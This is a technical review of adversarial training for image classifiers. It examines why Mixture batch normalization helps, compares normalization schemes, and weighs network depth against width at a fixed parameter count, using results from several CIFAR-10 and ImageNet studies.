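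However, Xie and Yuille found that mixed training stayed robust with ordinary batch normalization at ε = 8. They cited similar reports for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and reasoned that small perturbations and simple images leave a smaller gap between the clean and adversarial domains.

The account fits these results but fits the table above less well. If one set of statistics suited neither kind of image, accuracy should also suffer on clean images and under short attacks. Yet the fully mixed network was within a point of standard training on clean images, and it beat the network trained only on adversarial images under PGD-10 and PGD-20. It fell behind only when the test attack ran longer than the 30 steps used in training. This looks more like a network that has learned to withstand one length of attack than like bad normalization.

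### Separating the statistics from the affine parameters

Mixture BN gives clean and adversarial images separate means and variances, as well as separate affine parameters (the learned scale γ and shift β). Xie and Yuille attributed its effect to the separate statistics. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the two changes separately, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a 10-step training attack. Where a network had two sets of statistics or affine parameters, the figures below are for the set used for adversarial images.

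| Statistics | Affine parameters | Clean, ε = 8 (%) | PGD-10, ε = 8 (%) | AutoAttack, ε = 8 (%) | Clean, ε = 16 (%) | PGD-10, ε = 16 (%) | AutoAttack, ε = 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 88.06 | 49.75 | 7.03 | 93.70 | 29.86 | 0.48 |
| Separate | Separate | 82.77 | 51.33 | 46.19 | 61.84 | 31.67 | 23.14 |
| Shared | Separate | 81.86 | 50.99 | 44.63 | 60.02 | 30.89 | 23.43 |
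| Separate | Shared | 85.49 | 49.39 | 42.96 | 55.91 | 21.92 | 10.64 |

At ε = 16, the budget that Xie and Yuille used, separate affine parameters alone did as well as full Mixture BN under AutoAttack (23.43% against 23.14%), while separate statistics alone reached only 10.64%. The small difference between the first two isn't meaningful, since Zhang and colleagues report 22.51% for Mixture BN in other tables. At ε = 8, separate statistics alone gave most of the benefit, so separating them can help, but it isn't necessary, and at a large budget it isn't enough.

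Zhang and colleagues also normalized adversarial images with the means and variances of clean images, and clean images with those of adversarial ones. AutoAttack accuracy was 22.40% with this swap and 22.51% without it. If the two domains were incompatible, the swap should have reduced accuracy much more.

That leaves the plot that Xie and Yuille offered as direct evidence of two domains. They had taken 20 channels from a Mixture BN network and shown that the running means and variances in the two copies were far apart, with larger values for adversarial images. The trouble is that a layer's statistics depend on the layers before it as well as on the images. Whatever images go in, normalization with their own batch statistics gives a channel mean 0 and variance 1, and the affine step then gives

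$$y = \gamma\hat{x} + \beta, \qquad \text{mean}(y) = \beta, \qquad \text{variance}(y) = \gamma^2$$

If the two copies have learned different values of γ and β, the next layer receives inputs with different means and variances even for the same images.

Zhang and colleagues recomputed the statistics with the affine parameters held fixed. Clean and adversarial images had nearly the same means and variances in every layer when they went through the same copy of these parameters, but even identical images had very different ones when they went through different copies. By this measure, adversarial images were also no further from clean images than images with random noise of the same size. Random noise at ε = 16 lowered a standard network's accuracy from 94.0% to 86.6%, while an attack lowered it to zero, so the distance between the statistics is a poor measure of how much a perturbation harms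 accuracy.

The affine parameters in batch normalization are a tiny part of a network, about 150,000 of roughly 60 million weights in ResNet-152, but they act on every channel of every layer. In *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022) got some robustness on CIFAR-10 by adversarially fine-tuning only the batch normalization layers.

### Two tasks instead of two domains

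Zhang and colleagues proposed that mixed training involves two tasks rather than two domains, and that these tasks, accuracy on clean images and robustness on adversarial ones, compete for the same weights. Mixture BN helps because it gives each task some weights of its own. On this view, other task-specific weights should also help, as should anything that brings the two tasks closer together.

At ε = 16, a network with ordinary batch normalization throughout but two final linear classifiers reached 16.50% under AutoAttack. This is clearly worse than Mixture BN but well above the 0.48% reached when everything was shared. A second experiment, also at ε = 16, used a single classifier and added a loss term that penalizes any difference between the network's outputs for a clean image and for its adversarial version. AutoAttack accuracy rose to 23.60%, and clean accuracy was 68.86%, seven points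 above Mixture BN.

The result with the added penalty is the strongest evidence against the two-domain account. The network used one set of statistics and one set of affine parameters, trained on both clean and adversarial images throughout, and was as robust as Mixture BN. Shared statistics therefore did not make the problem with ordinary mixed training unavoidable.

The two-task hypothesis is rather loose. Results with extra weights and with a different loss both confirm it, and it is hard to say what result would count against it. It also doesn't explain why the failure shows up mainly under strong attacks. It is better supported than the idea it replaces, but mostly because it is a weaker claim.

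### What carries over from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

An experiment with ResNet-18 on 32 × 32 images can refute a general claim, such as the claim that mixed training needs separate statistics to be robust, but it can't show how much each part of Mixture BN contributed in a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. That setting has larger images, a thousand classes and far more layers in which a mismatch could build up.

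Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that mixed training also fails on CIFAR-10. Xie and Yuille had listed it among the datasets where mixed training already works, which gave them a further reason to doubt that CIFAR-10 was relevant. In the top row of those results, the fully shared network has 49.75% accuracy at ε = 8 under PGD-10 but only 7.03% under AutoAttack, so the short attack hides the failure. The ImageNet exception at ε = 8 might have a similar explanation, because Xie and Yuille tested with PGD towards random targets.

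*Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, 2022) tests this on ImageNet. It trains ResNet-50 on clean and adversarial images at ε = 4, using a two-step attack in training and an untargeted 40-step attack in testing. When clean and adversarial images shared both the batch normalization statistics and the affine parameters, robust accuracy fell almost to zero by the end of training. Mixture BN kept it above 34%. Sharing the statistics and separating only the affine parameters worked equally well, as on CIFAR-10.

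The next experiments used layer normalization and group normalization, which need no batch statistics because they normalize each image separately. With both, robust accuracy was unstable during training and again ended near zero, which would not be expected if batch statistics caused the failure on mixed batches. Separate affine parameters fixed the problem in both cases.

A vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and has no batch normalization, failed in the same way. Mixed training gave it 82.37% clean accuracy and no robustness. Rebuffi and colleagues then gave it two classification tokens, one for clean images and one for adversarial images. Each token is a vector of 768 learned numbers that the model processes along with the patches. With the adversarial token, the model's accuracy under PGD-40 was 49.87%. Training on adversarial images alone gave 56.19%, so the two aims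 still conflicted.

The result for group normalization contradicts Xie and Yuille, whose ResNet-152 kept 39.0% with it. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the difference to their test attack, which is untargeted and therefore harder to withstand. That may be right, but their training attack was also much shorter, with two steps instead of 30. In Xie and Yuille's own runs, a shorter training attack was enough to destroy the robustness of a mixed network with ordinary batch normalization. Telling the two explanations apart would require running the untargeted attack on a group-normalized network trained with 30 steps.

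The evidence against the batch normalization statistics is also strong on ImageNet, at least for a 50-layer network with a small perturbation budget. Nobody seems to have separated the effect of the statistics from that of the affine parameters in ResNet-152 at ε = 16.

### When batch and running statistics disagree

Training without clean images avoids the mixing problem, but Xie and Yuille found another problem with it. In standard training, batch and running statistics usually agree by the end, so using running statistics at test time does little harm. In their adversarially trained ResNet-152, the batch means had converged to the running means, but the batch variances on some channels had not converged to the running variances.

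The effect on a channel is easy to work out. When the means agree, the normalized value at test time is the training value multiplied by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_B^2+\kappa}{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2+\kappa}}$$

where κ is the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the batch variance is 20% above the running variance, values come out about 10% larger at test time than in training. During training, the next normalization layer would remove such an error, because it rescales whatever it receives. At test time its scale is fixed, so it passes the error on.

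The remedy was to use running statistics for the last ten of the 110 training epochs, so that the network finishes training as the same function it will be at test time. This required no extra computation and raised robust accuracy from 39.2% to 42.2%. Xie and Yuille repeated the comparison in twelve settings, combining three training methods with four lengths of training attack, and robust accuracy rose in all of them, by 1.3 to 3.3 points. That consistency makes this one of the better-supported findings in their paper, even though each setting was run only once.

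*Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) describes a related mismatch, in which running statistics computed from clean images don't suit adversarial ones. Using the statistics of the current test batch instead improved robustness, though the batch has to be large. This mismatch can't fully explain Xie and Yuille's case, because their running statistics came from adversarial images. They didn't explain why the variances failed to settle.

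The source of the 3.0-point gain matters for the depth result. The next table compares this gain with the gain from adding layers, both measured on Xie and Yuille's networks.

| Change | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | PGD-500 | PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running statistics in the last 10 epochs, 152 layers | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +2.2 | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| From 152 to 338 layers | +3.3 | +3.1 | +2.9 | +2.7 | +2.5 | +2.4 |

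Running statistics and added layers gave similar gains under attacks of 100 steps or more. Under shorter attacks and on clean images, running statistics gave no gain, while added layers still helped, slightly more on clean images than under attack. So depth is probably not just another way of repairing the mismatch.

### From a failure of mixing to a lack of layers

Xie and Yuille argued for deeper networks because the statistics for clean and adversarial images remained different in Mixture BN. They inferred that ResNet-152 couldn't learn one representation for both kinds of image, and therefore that it might be too small.

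Neither step is well supported. Zhang and colleagues' reanalysis shows that different affine parameters produce the same separation in the statistics, so that separation is weak evidence of separate representations. Xie and Yuille's own group-normalized network also counts against the argument. It had 152 layers and shared every weight between clean and adversarial images, and by their test it was about as robust as a network trained only on adversarial images. If one representation could serve both kinds of image in that network, the number of layers wasn't the obstacle.

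Rebuffi and colleagues found that group normalization fails under a harder attack, which could be raised as an objection. But their remedy was a separate set of affine parameters in a 50-layer network, and Zhang and colleagues' remedy was an extra term in the loss, which added no weights. It's hard to see either remedy as making up for missing layers.

Training ResNet-638 on mixed batches with ordinary batch normalization would also have tested the idea directly, but Xie and Yuille didn't report this experiment. If ResNet-152 failed on mixed batches because it was too shallow, the deeper network should have recovered a good part of the 18.3 points.

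The doubtful reason for running the depth experiment doesn't invalidate its result, though. All five networks in the depth series trained only on adversarial images, so none of them normalized a mixture of clean and adversarial images, and the problem with clean images can't have caused the trend. But we lose one argument for why depth should help, and the explanation that ResNet-152 underfits now needs separate evidence.

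All five networks had the remedy for the mismatch between batch and running statistics, which makes the comparison between them fair, but the remedy's effect is known only at 152 layers. ResNet-638 has more than four times as many normalization layers through which an error in scale could pass. If the remedy added 5 points at 638 layers, compared with 3 at 152, the gain from the extra depth would have been 2.5 points without it instead of 4.5. The remedy could also add less at greater depth, in which case it would hide part of the gain.

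The accuracies under different attacks make a large effect of this kind unlikely. At 152 layers, the mismatch reduced accuracy only under long attacks. If much more of the mismatch had remained in the deeper networks after the remedy, they should have lost clearly more accuracy than ResNet-152 between PGD-10 and PGD-2000, but ResNet-638 lost 10.5 points and ResNet-152 lost 10.2. Running statistics also made no difference under PGD-10, where ResNet-638 was still 4.8 points ahead of ResNet-152, so much of the advantage of depth would probably remain without them. Training ResNet-638 and a network of intermediate depth with batch statistics to the end would settle the question.

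These effects are large enough that they can distort comparisons between models from different papers. ResNet-152 reached 43.3% with running statistics in the last ten epochs and 2,048 images per batch instead of 4,096. That is 4.1 points above the same network without either change, nearly as large as the 4.5-point gain from quadrupling the number of layers.

### Adversarial training without batch normalization

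Whether removing batch normalization helps seems to depend on whether the training batches contain clean images.

Sridhar, Sitawarin and Wagner (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Training Instability with Batch Normalization*, compared training on adversarial images alone with training on a mix of clean and adversarial images, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16. With adversarial images alone, batch normalization raised AutoAttack accuracy from 21.33% to 24.26% and clean accuracy from 55.84% to 66.44%. In mixed training, it lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 16.47% to 12.46%. Mixed training was about five points less robust without batch normalization and about twelve points less robust with it. Some of this gap comes from competition between the clean and adversarial losses, and some comes from batch normalization.

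Batch normalization's benefit in adversarial-only training is what matters for the depth series. Sridhar and colleagues attributed this benefit to smoother optimization, with smaller gradients and less fluctuation in the inputs to late layers. It also grew with the perturbation budget. In a smaller convolutional network, batch normalization added 4.9 points under AutoAttack at ε = 8 and 5.6 points at ε = 16. One would expect it to help particularly in a 638-layer network trained at ε = 16, so simply deleting its batch normalization layers would be a poor test of the depth result.

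The main attempt at adversarial training without batch normalization on ImageNet is NoFrost (normalizer-free robust training), from *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022). They used a version of ResNet that standardizes each layer's weights instead of its activations, and trained it on equal parts clean and adversarial images at ε = 8 with a 10-step attack. The test attacks took 20 steps, and they used a fast version of AutoAttack with only its two Auto-PGD attacks.

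| Network | Normalization | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack, fast version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-26 | Batch normalization | 52.65 | 10.55 | 3.78 |
| ResNet-26 | None (NoFrost) | 70.13 | 12.24 | 5.04 |
| ResNet-50 | Batch normalization | 59.28 | 13.57 | 6.23 |
| ResNet-50 | None (NoFrost) | 74.06 | 22.45 | 9.36 |

The NoFrost paper's abstract reports a PGD accuracy of 23.56% for its ResNet-50, but its results table reports 22.45%. With either figure, much of NoFrost's advantage disappears under a stronger attack. The advantage is 8.9 points under PGD-20 and 3.1 under AutoAttack. The same network had 36.11% accuracy under an attack that adds momentum to the gradient steps, nearly four times its AutoAttack accuracy, which suggests that its gradients are misleading for simple attacks. Rebuffi and colleagues likewise warned that removing batch normalization harms robustness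 to stronger attacks.

The gain in clean accuracy, 14.8 points for ResNet-50, depends on the baseline. In Wang and colleagues' runs, mixed training with batch normalization lowered clean accuracy by 16.8 points compared with standard training. In Xie and Yuille's runs, it lowered clean accuracy by only 0.9 points, at twice the budget. The CIFAR-10 results differ in the same way. At ε = 16, Sridhar and colleagues' mixed network with batch normalization classified 51% of clean images correctly, while Zhang and colleagues' network, with much the same architecture, classified 94% correctly.

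One possible cause is how the code batches clean and adversarial images. If both kinds go through the network in one batch, they share batch statistics. If they go through one after the other, each kind has its own batch statistics in training, but the running statistics used at test time average over both and fit neither. That would create a train-test mismatch in addition to the mixing. This explanation is a guess, but two papers that both describe "mixed training with batch normalization" could have used different computations.

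NoFrost provides little evidence about the networks in the depth series because Wang and colleagues' comparison doesn't include a network with batch normalization trained purely on adversarial images, the method Xie and Yuille used.

### Depth and normalization varied together

No published study appears to have varied depth and normalization independently in adversarial-only training on ImageNet. Several come close, but each differs from the depth series in an important way.

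In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) tested how deep a network with batch normalization can be and still train. They used standard training on MNIST and fully connected networks with 384 units per layer. An existing theory predicted that batch normalization would make gradients explode as depth grows, preventing training beyond about 40 layers, and the experiments matched this prediction. The limit rose with the batch size and then levelled off. Networks without batch normalization trained at greater depths, although the deepest needed a lower learning rate with large batches. The robustness of the networks without batch normalization increased with depth.

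This limit doesn't carry over to ResNets, whose shortcuts give the gradient a path around each block, so it doesn't show that Xie and Yuille chose a layer that works against very deep networks. ResNet-638 trained with batch normalization, and so did the 1,202-layer network of He and colleagues on CIFAR-10.

Other networks in the same paper did not show the rise in robustness. Galloway and colleagues also trained VGG networks, which are convolutional networks without shortcuts, on CIFAR-10. Without batch normalization, accuracy under PGD fell from 55.6% at 8 layers to 40.3% at 13. With batch normalization, accuracy was lower at both depths (40.6% and 28.5%) and changed little from 13 to 19 layers.

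In publicly available VGG networks trained on ImageNet, batch normalization lowered top-5 accuracy under PGD attack by 8.5 to 11.0 points at each of four depths, and the drop didn't grow with depth. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the true class is among the network's five best guesses.

Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, found the same kind of loss in ResNets with standard training on ImageNet. Their main attack limits the overall length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. Layer and group normalization also made the networks less robust to it. In adversarial training, however, batch normalization had only a limited influence on how steady a network's gradients are around an image, which they use to measure how robust its features are.

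Together with Wang and colleagues' two networks, this gives three small grids on ImageNet:

| Source | Training | Layers | Attack | With batch normalization (%) | Without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galloway and colleagues | Standard | 11 to 19 | PGD, top-5 accuracy | 26.1 to 24.5 | 37.1 to 34.2 |
| Benz and colleagues | Standard | 18 to 50 | PGD, limited length | 16.8 to 19.5 | 30.4 to 28.0 |
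| Wang and colleagues | Mixed | 26 to 50 | AutoAttack, fast version | 3.8 to 6.2 | 5.0 to 9.4 |

Under standard training, adding layers changed robustness only slightly, and in both directions, with or without batch normalization. Under mixed training, adding layers helped in both cases. Going from ResNet-26 to ResNet-50, which doubles the number of blocks from 8 to 16, added 2.5 points with batch normalization and 4.3 without. The gains are closer as ratios, at 1.65 and 1.86 times the starting accuracy.

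This is the closest thing to a test of whether the benefit of depth depends on batch normalization, and the results give no sign that it does. If anything, depth helped more without batch normalization. But both networks are shallow, and the benefit of doubling the depth at 26 layers may have little relation to the benefit at 300.

Theory points to a possible danger at great depth. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, studied the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a network's output and the change in input that caused it. They proved that for m layers with batch normalization there are weights for which

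$$\mathrm{Lip} \;\geq\; C e^{\gamma m}$$

where C and γ (here not the affine scale) are positive constants that don't depend on m. The constant can therefore grow exponentially with depth, even when every weight matrix is a rotation or reflection that preserves lengths.

Their proof compares two nearly identical batches. Some directions in the data are missing from one batch and present but extremely faint in the other. Normalization can amplify the faint directions layer after layer, while the missing ones stay missing, so the outputs move far apart. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, Soleymani and colleagues found that noise that adds new directions to an image does more harm than an equal amount of noise that doesn't.

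The theorem is only a limited concern for ResNet-638. It shows that bad weights exist but not that training finds them, and it covers only networks without shortcuts. It also depends on normalization by the current batch, but Xie and Yuille's networks used running statistics at test time and in the last ten training epochs. Running statistics turn each normalization layer into a fixed linear function that can't adapt its scale to a faint signal. The networks' measured robustness also rose with depth, whereas an explosion that mattered in practice should have lowered it.

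Other recent work studies the normalization layers without varying depth. *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization* (2025) uses Stein shrinkage, a classical method for estimating many means at once, to estimate the means and variances in these layers when an attacker perturbs the data. In *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, Zeise and Vlaar adversarially train only part of a network at a time to isolate what the batch normalization layers contribute.

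The missing experiment could use networks much shallower than 638 layers. It would take four runs, training ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 only on adversarial images, once each with batch normalization and once each with group normalization. If ResNet-152 improved on ResNet-50 by about as much with either kind of normalization, batch statistics would be an unlikely explanation for the benefit of depth, at least up to 152 layers. If it improved only with batch normalization, the depth series would have to be read as a result about networks with batch normalization.

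## Depth against width at a fixed number of parameters

The deeper networks that Xie and Yuille trained were also larger, so their experiment can't separate the effect of depth from that of size. A fairer test makes the network narrower as it gets deeper, to keep the number of parameters the same. Two ImageNet studies, by largely the same people, did this and found a network somewhat deeper than ResNet-50 to be about three points more robust. Most of the gain comes before 100 layers. Both studies searched with one-step adversarial training, which can fail abruptly, so their results at greater depths are hard to interpret. Neither measured whether the same changes help standard training just as much.

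### Moving blocks between stages

In *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained more than 150 networks on ImageNet to see which parts of an architecture matter for robustness. To make so many runs feasible, they used fast adversarial training, which takes one attack step per weight update, lasts only 15 epochs and can train a ResNet-50 in under 13 hours. They trained with a perturbation budget of ε = 5. The robust accuracies below are for an untargeted PGD-10 attack at ε = 4 unless another budget is given.

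Peng and colleagues kept ResNet-50's widths and moved blocks between stages, trying 36 arrangements of about the same size with three to six stages. The best had 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks in its four stages, where ResNet-50 has 3, 4, 6 and 3. A block in the last stage has as many weights as four blocks in the third, so removing two from the last stage freed 8.9 million weights, enough for the 13 blocks added elsewhere. The new network has 83 layers and almost exactly as many parameters as ResNet-50. Robust accuracy rose from 30.43% to 33.33%, and clean accuracy from 56.09% to 57.35%.

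Luck probably contributed to the best result of the 36 single runs, but not much in this case. A follow-up study, *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023), trained ResNet-50 and a similar 5-8-13-1 network three times each. Robust accuracy was 30.59% for ResNet-50 and 33.87% for the 5-8-13-1 network, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.10 points.

The total number of blocks predicts robust accuracy fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.77 across ResNet-50 and the 22 other four-stage arrangements. The placement of the blocks also matters. A network with 2, 12, 12 and 1 blocks in its four stages has the same total of 27 as the best one, but its robust accuracy was only 31.45%.

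Networks with the same number of parameters can require different amounts of computation. A block adds the same amount of computation in any stage, so adding 11 blocks increases the computation in a forward pass by about 60%. Some of the 2.9-point gain may come from this extra computation.

### Seven networks from 26 to 326 layers

In another sweep, the RobArch study changed depth and width in opposite directions in every stage. All seven networks have 25.2 to 25.7 million parameters.

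| Blocks per stage | Layers | Channels in stage 3 | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-10, ε = 2 (%) | PGD-10, ε = 4 (%) | PGD-10, ε = 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-4-1 | 26 | 428 | 54.28 | 41.16 | 29.10 | 11.83 |
| 2-4-7-1 | 44 | 364 | 57.25 | 43.60 | 31.52 | 13.59 |
| 4-6-10-1 | 65 | 320 | 57.08 | 44.18 | 32.32 | 14.46 |
| 5-8-13-1 | 83 | 288 | 57.24 | 44.69 | 33.05 | 15.36 |
| 8-12-20-2 | 128 | 236 | 57.74 | 44.79 | 33.15 | 14.87 |
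| 10-16-26-2 | 164 | 214 | 61.36 | 44.92 | 27.23 | 5.67 |
| 20-32-52-4 | 326 | 154 | 55.76 | 43.28 | 31.31 | 13.03 |

The layer counts follow from the number of blocks, and the channels are those of the 3 × 3 convolutions.

At ε = 4, robust accuracy rises by 4.0 points from 26 to 83 layers and by 0.1 from 83 to 128. It falls sharply at 164 layers and recovers most of the way at 326. Each result comes from a single run, but the rise over the first four networks is far larger than the variation between repeated runs in *Robust Principles*.

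The published widths imply that computation grows by about 40% from 26 to 83 layers and by less than 10% from 83 to 326. Parameters and computation thus both stay nearly constant from 83 layers on, and added depth brings almost no benefit. The 326-layer network is 1.7 points less robust than the 83-layer one and 1.5 points less accurate on clean images. The deeper network may need more than 15 epochs of training.

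### Larger budgets

Peng and colleagues next combined the 5-8-13-1 arrangement with several other improvements, including a smooth activation function, and enlarged the resulting network in different ways.

| Parameters (millions) | How the network grew | Blocks per stage | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-10, ε = 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | Starting point | 5-8-13-1 | 62.27 | 39.88 |
| 46 | Larger kernels (5 × 5) | 5-8-13-1 | 63.82 | 41.00 |
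| 46 | Wider | 5-8-13-1 | 63.52 | 41.43 |
| 46 | Deeper | 7-11-18-1 | 64.40 | 42.06 |
| 104 | Larger kernels (7 × 7) | 7-11-18-1 | 64.08 | 40.70 |
| 104 | Wider | 7-11-18-1 | 66.08 | 43.81 |
| 104 | Deeper and narrower than the row above | 8-13-21-2 | 64.91 | 43.09 |
| 104 | Deeper and narrower still | 10-16-26-2 | 65.28 | 42.85 |

Going deeper appears to work best at 46 million parameters, and going wider at 104 million. But the "deeper" network at 46 million must also be wider than the 26-million-parameter starting point. It has about 1.4 times as many blocks, which alone would bring the count to 37 million at most. *Robust Principles* confirms this, giving widths 17 to 21% larger than at 26 million for what appears to be the same network. The comparison at 46 million is therefore between a network that grew in both depth and width and one that grew by a third in width alone.

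The best depth tried was 37 blocks, or about 113 layers, at both 46 million and 104 million parameters. It did better than 27 blocks at the smaller size and better than 44 or 54 at the larger, so the preference for depth never really reversed. Peng and colleagues reported no network deeper than 37 blocks at the smaller size and none shallower at the larger, so the true optimum could differ between the two sizes.

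The two deeper networks at 104 million parameters also had a second block in the last stage, where Peng and colleagues found that extra blocks help least. In the widened network, one block in that stage takes up more than a tenth of all the weights. A second one leaves fewer weights for the earlier stages, which may explain part of the drop.

All these margins are small. Going deeper was better by 0.63 points at 46 million parameters, and going wider was better by 0.72 points at 104 million. Repeated runs in *Robust Principles* had standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.31 points under the same attack, so single runs leave some doubt about which is better at either size.

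### The width-depth ratio

*Robust Principles* tries to turn the trade-off into a rule that applies to networks with any number of stages. For a network with n stages, it defines

$$\text{width-depth ratio} = \frac{1}{n-1}\left(\frac{W_1}{D_1}+\frac{W_2}{D_2}+\cdots+\frac{W_{n-1}}{D_{n-1}}\right)$$

where D_i is the number of blocks in stage i and W_i is the number of channels in its 3 × 3 convolutions. The formula leaves out the last stage because a smaller last stage can be more robust. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reported this on CIFAR-10, where narrowing either of the first two stages did harm instead.

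A low ratio means a deep, narrow network. Standard ResNets all have the same widths, so their ratios depend only on how many blocks each stage has:

$$\text{ResNet-50:}\quad \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{64}{3}+\tfrac{128}{4}+\tfrac{256}{6}\right) = 32.0$$

$$\text{ResNet-152:}\quad \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{64}{3}+\tfrac{128}{8}+\tfrac{256}{36}\right) \approx 14.8$$

$$\text{ResNet-200:}\quad \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{64}{3}+\tfrac{128}{24}+\tfrac{256}{36}\right) \approx 11.3$$

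To find the best ratio of width to depth, Peng and colleagues randomly sampled networks with three to six stages, up to 60 blocks per stage and up to 1,000 channels, keeping the total near 26 million parameters. They trained each network with the one-step recipe. Clean and robust accuracy tended to fall as the ratio rose, but when it was very close to zero, training became unstable and robustness suffered. They gave no threshold for this. They selected the most accurate tenth of the networks under each of three attack budgets, and the range of ratios common to all three groups was 7.5 to 13.5.

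By this measure, ResNet-50 is much too wide for its depth, ResNet-152 is slightly too wide, and ResNet-200 is about right. The range is only a rough guide, because the sampling also varied the number of stages and the amount of computation, and networks with five or six stages had already done badly in the RobArch runs.

The definition of width is also unclear for networks with grouped convolutions, which split the channels into groups and process each group separately. *Robust Principles* gives its own 26-million-parameter network a ratio of 8.99, based on widths of 36, 72 and 140. If those were the full widths, the network would have fewer than 10 million parameters, so they must be the channels in one of two groups. Counting all the channels doubles the ratio to about 18, outside the recommended range. The same ambiguity affects the 164-layer network that did badly in the RobArch sweep.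 Its ratio is 8.8 with all channels counted, well inside the range, and 4.4 with one group counted.

If the rule keeps the ratio of width to depth fixed in every stage, width grows in proportion to depth. The number of weights in a stage grows roughly as width squared times depth, so doubling the depth takes about eight times as many parameters. Going from 27 blocks to the 212 of ResNet-638 would multiply 26 million parameters by nearly 500, to more than 12 billion. ResNet-638 probably has no more than about 240 million. If the rule holds at that depth, a shallower and wider network of the same size should be more robust than ResNet-638.

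The average can hide this kind of imbalance. If all the blocks that ResNet-638 adds to ResNet-152 are in the third stage, that stage has 198 blocks and a ratio of only 1.3, but the whole network scores 12.9, which is inside the range. If the added blocks are spread proportionally over all the stages, the network scores 3.5. We can't use the rule to judge ResNet-638 without knowing which arrangement it has.

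### Catastrophic overfitting as a limit on depth

Peng and colleagues advise making a network deeper until catastrophic overfitting begins. That makes the limit partly a property of one-step training. To a first approximation, the loss near an image x is

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)$$

If the loss were linear inside the box of allowed perturbations, the worst perturbation would be δ = ε sign(∇L), which a one-step attack finds. But during training, the network can change so that the loss curves sharply inside the box. The one-step attack then follows the gradient at the starting point to a harmless perturbation, and the training loss falls even though an attack with several smaller steps still succeeds.

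Catastrophic overfitting is usually sudden. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 lost its accuracy under PGD-10 around epoch 13, while its accuracy under the one-step attack jumped. *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (2021) reports a similar collapse after 19 epochs and finds that training on multi-step adversarial examples avoids it.

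The 164-layer network in the RobArch sweep stayed robust to small perturbations but lost much of its robustness to larger ones. Its clean accuracy was 3.6 points above that of the 128-layer network, and its accuracy at ε = 2 was the highest of the seven networks, but its accuracy at ε = 8 fell to 5.67%.

Great depth is neither necessary nor sufficient for such a collapse. The 326-layer network didn't collapse, and neither did a standard ResNet-152, which has almost as many blocks as the network that did. ResNet-50 collapsed when Peng and colleagues changed only the kernel of its first convolution, from 7 × 7 to 5 × 5. The modified network classified 59.59% of clean images correctly, but only 0.09% under attack.

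Other one-step experiments also suggest that the recipe is fragile in general. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) describes catastrophic overfitting as a major challenge for one-step training from scratch, whatever the architecture or dataset. *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2024) found that most fast methods failed to prevent it on Tiny ImageNet with a cyclic learning rate, the type of schedule used in both ImageNet searches. Width may also raise the risk. In *ZeroGrad* (2021), a wide 34-layer network needed a stronger correction than ResNet-18 to stay stable, although the wide network was also deeper.

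With Xie and Yuille's 30-step training, networks kept improving with depth up to 638 layers, which makes one-step training a likely cause of the failure at 164 layers. But their deeper networks also had more parameters, so these results don't show whether a deep network would keep improving if it also had to become narrower.

The best multi-step evidence on that point comes from small images. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022), Huang, Lu and colleagues used a 10-step attack to train networks on CIFAR-10 with the amount of computation held fixed. They described each network by its depth share,

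$$r_D = \frac{\sum D_i}{\sum D_i + \sum W_i}$$

where W_i here is a widening factor, the number of channels relative to a standard narrow network. Robust accuracy rose until the depth share reached about 0.7 and then fell quickly. A common wide residual network, WRN-28-10, has a depth share of only 0.29, so this result also favours more depth than usual, up to a point. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) likewise found on CIFAR-10 that deeper models can do better at the same number of parameters.

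Huang and colleagues' optimum agrees surprisingly well with the range from ImageNet. Their smallest scaled network has 14 blocks in each of its first two stages, with 80 and 224 channels, for a width-depth ratio of 10.9. Their largest has nearly the same ratio, with almost twice as many blocks and, as the cube rule predicts, about eight times the computation. This supports a real limit on depth at a fixed size, even with multi-step training, at least on CIFAR-10.

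The decline at 104 million parameters on ImageNet looks more like this gradual limit than like catastrophic overfitting. Going from 37 to 54 blocks lowered clean accuracy from 66.08% to 65.28% and accuracy at ε = 8 from 22.50% to 21.42%. Catastrophic overfitting would normally have raised clean accuracy and reduced accuracy at ε = 8 far more. One-step training may still have influenced the result indirectly, because Peng and colleagues widened the network at this size partly out of concern that more depth would make training unstable.

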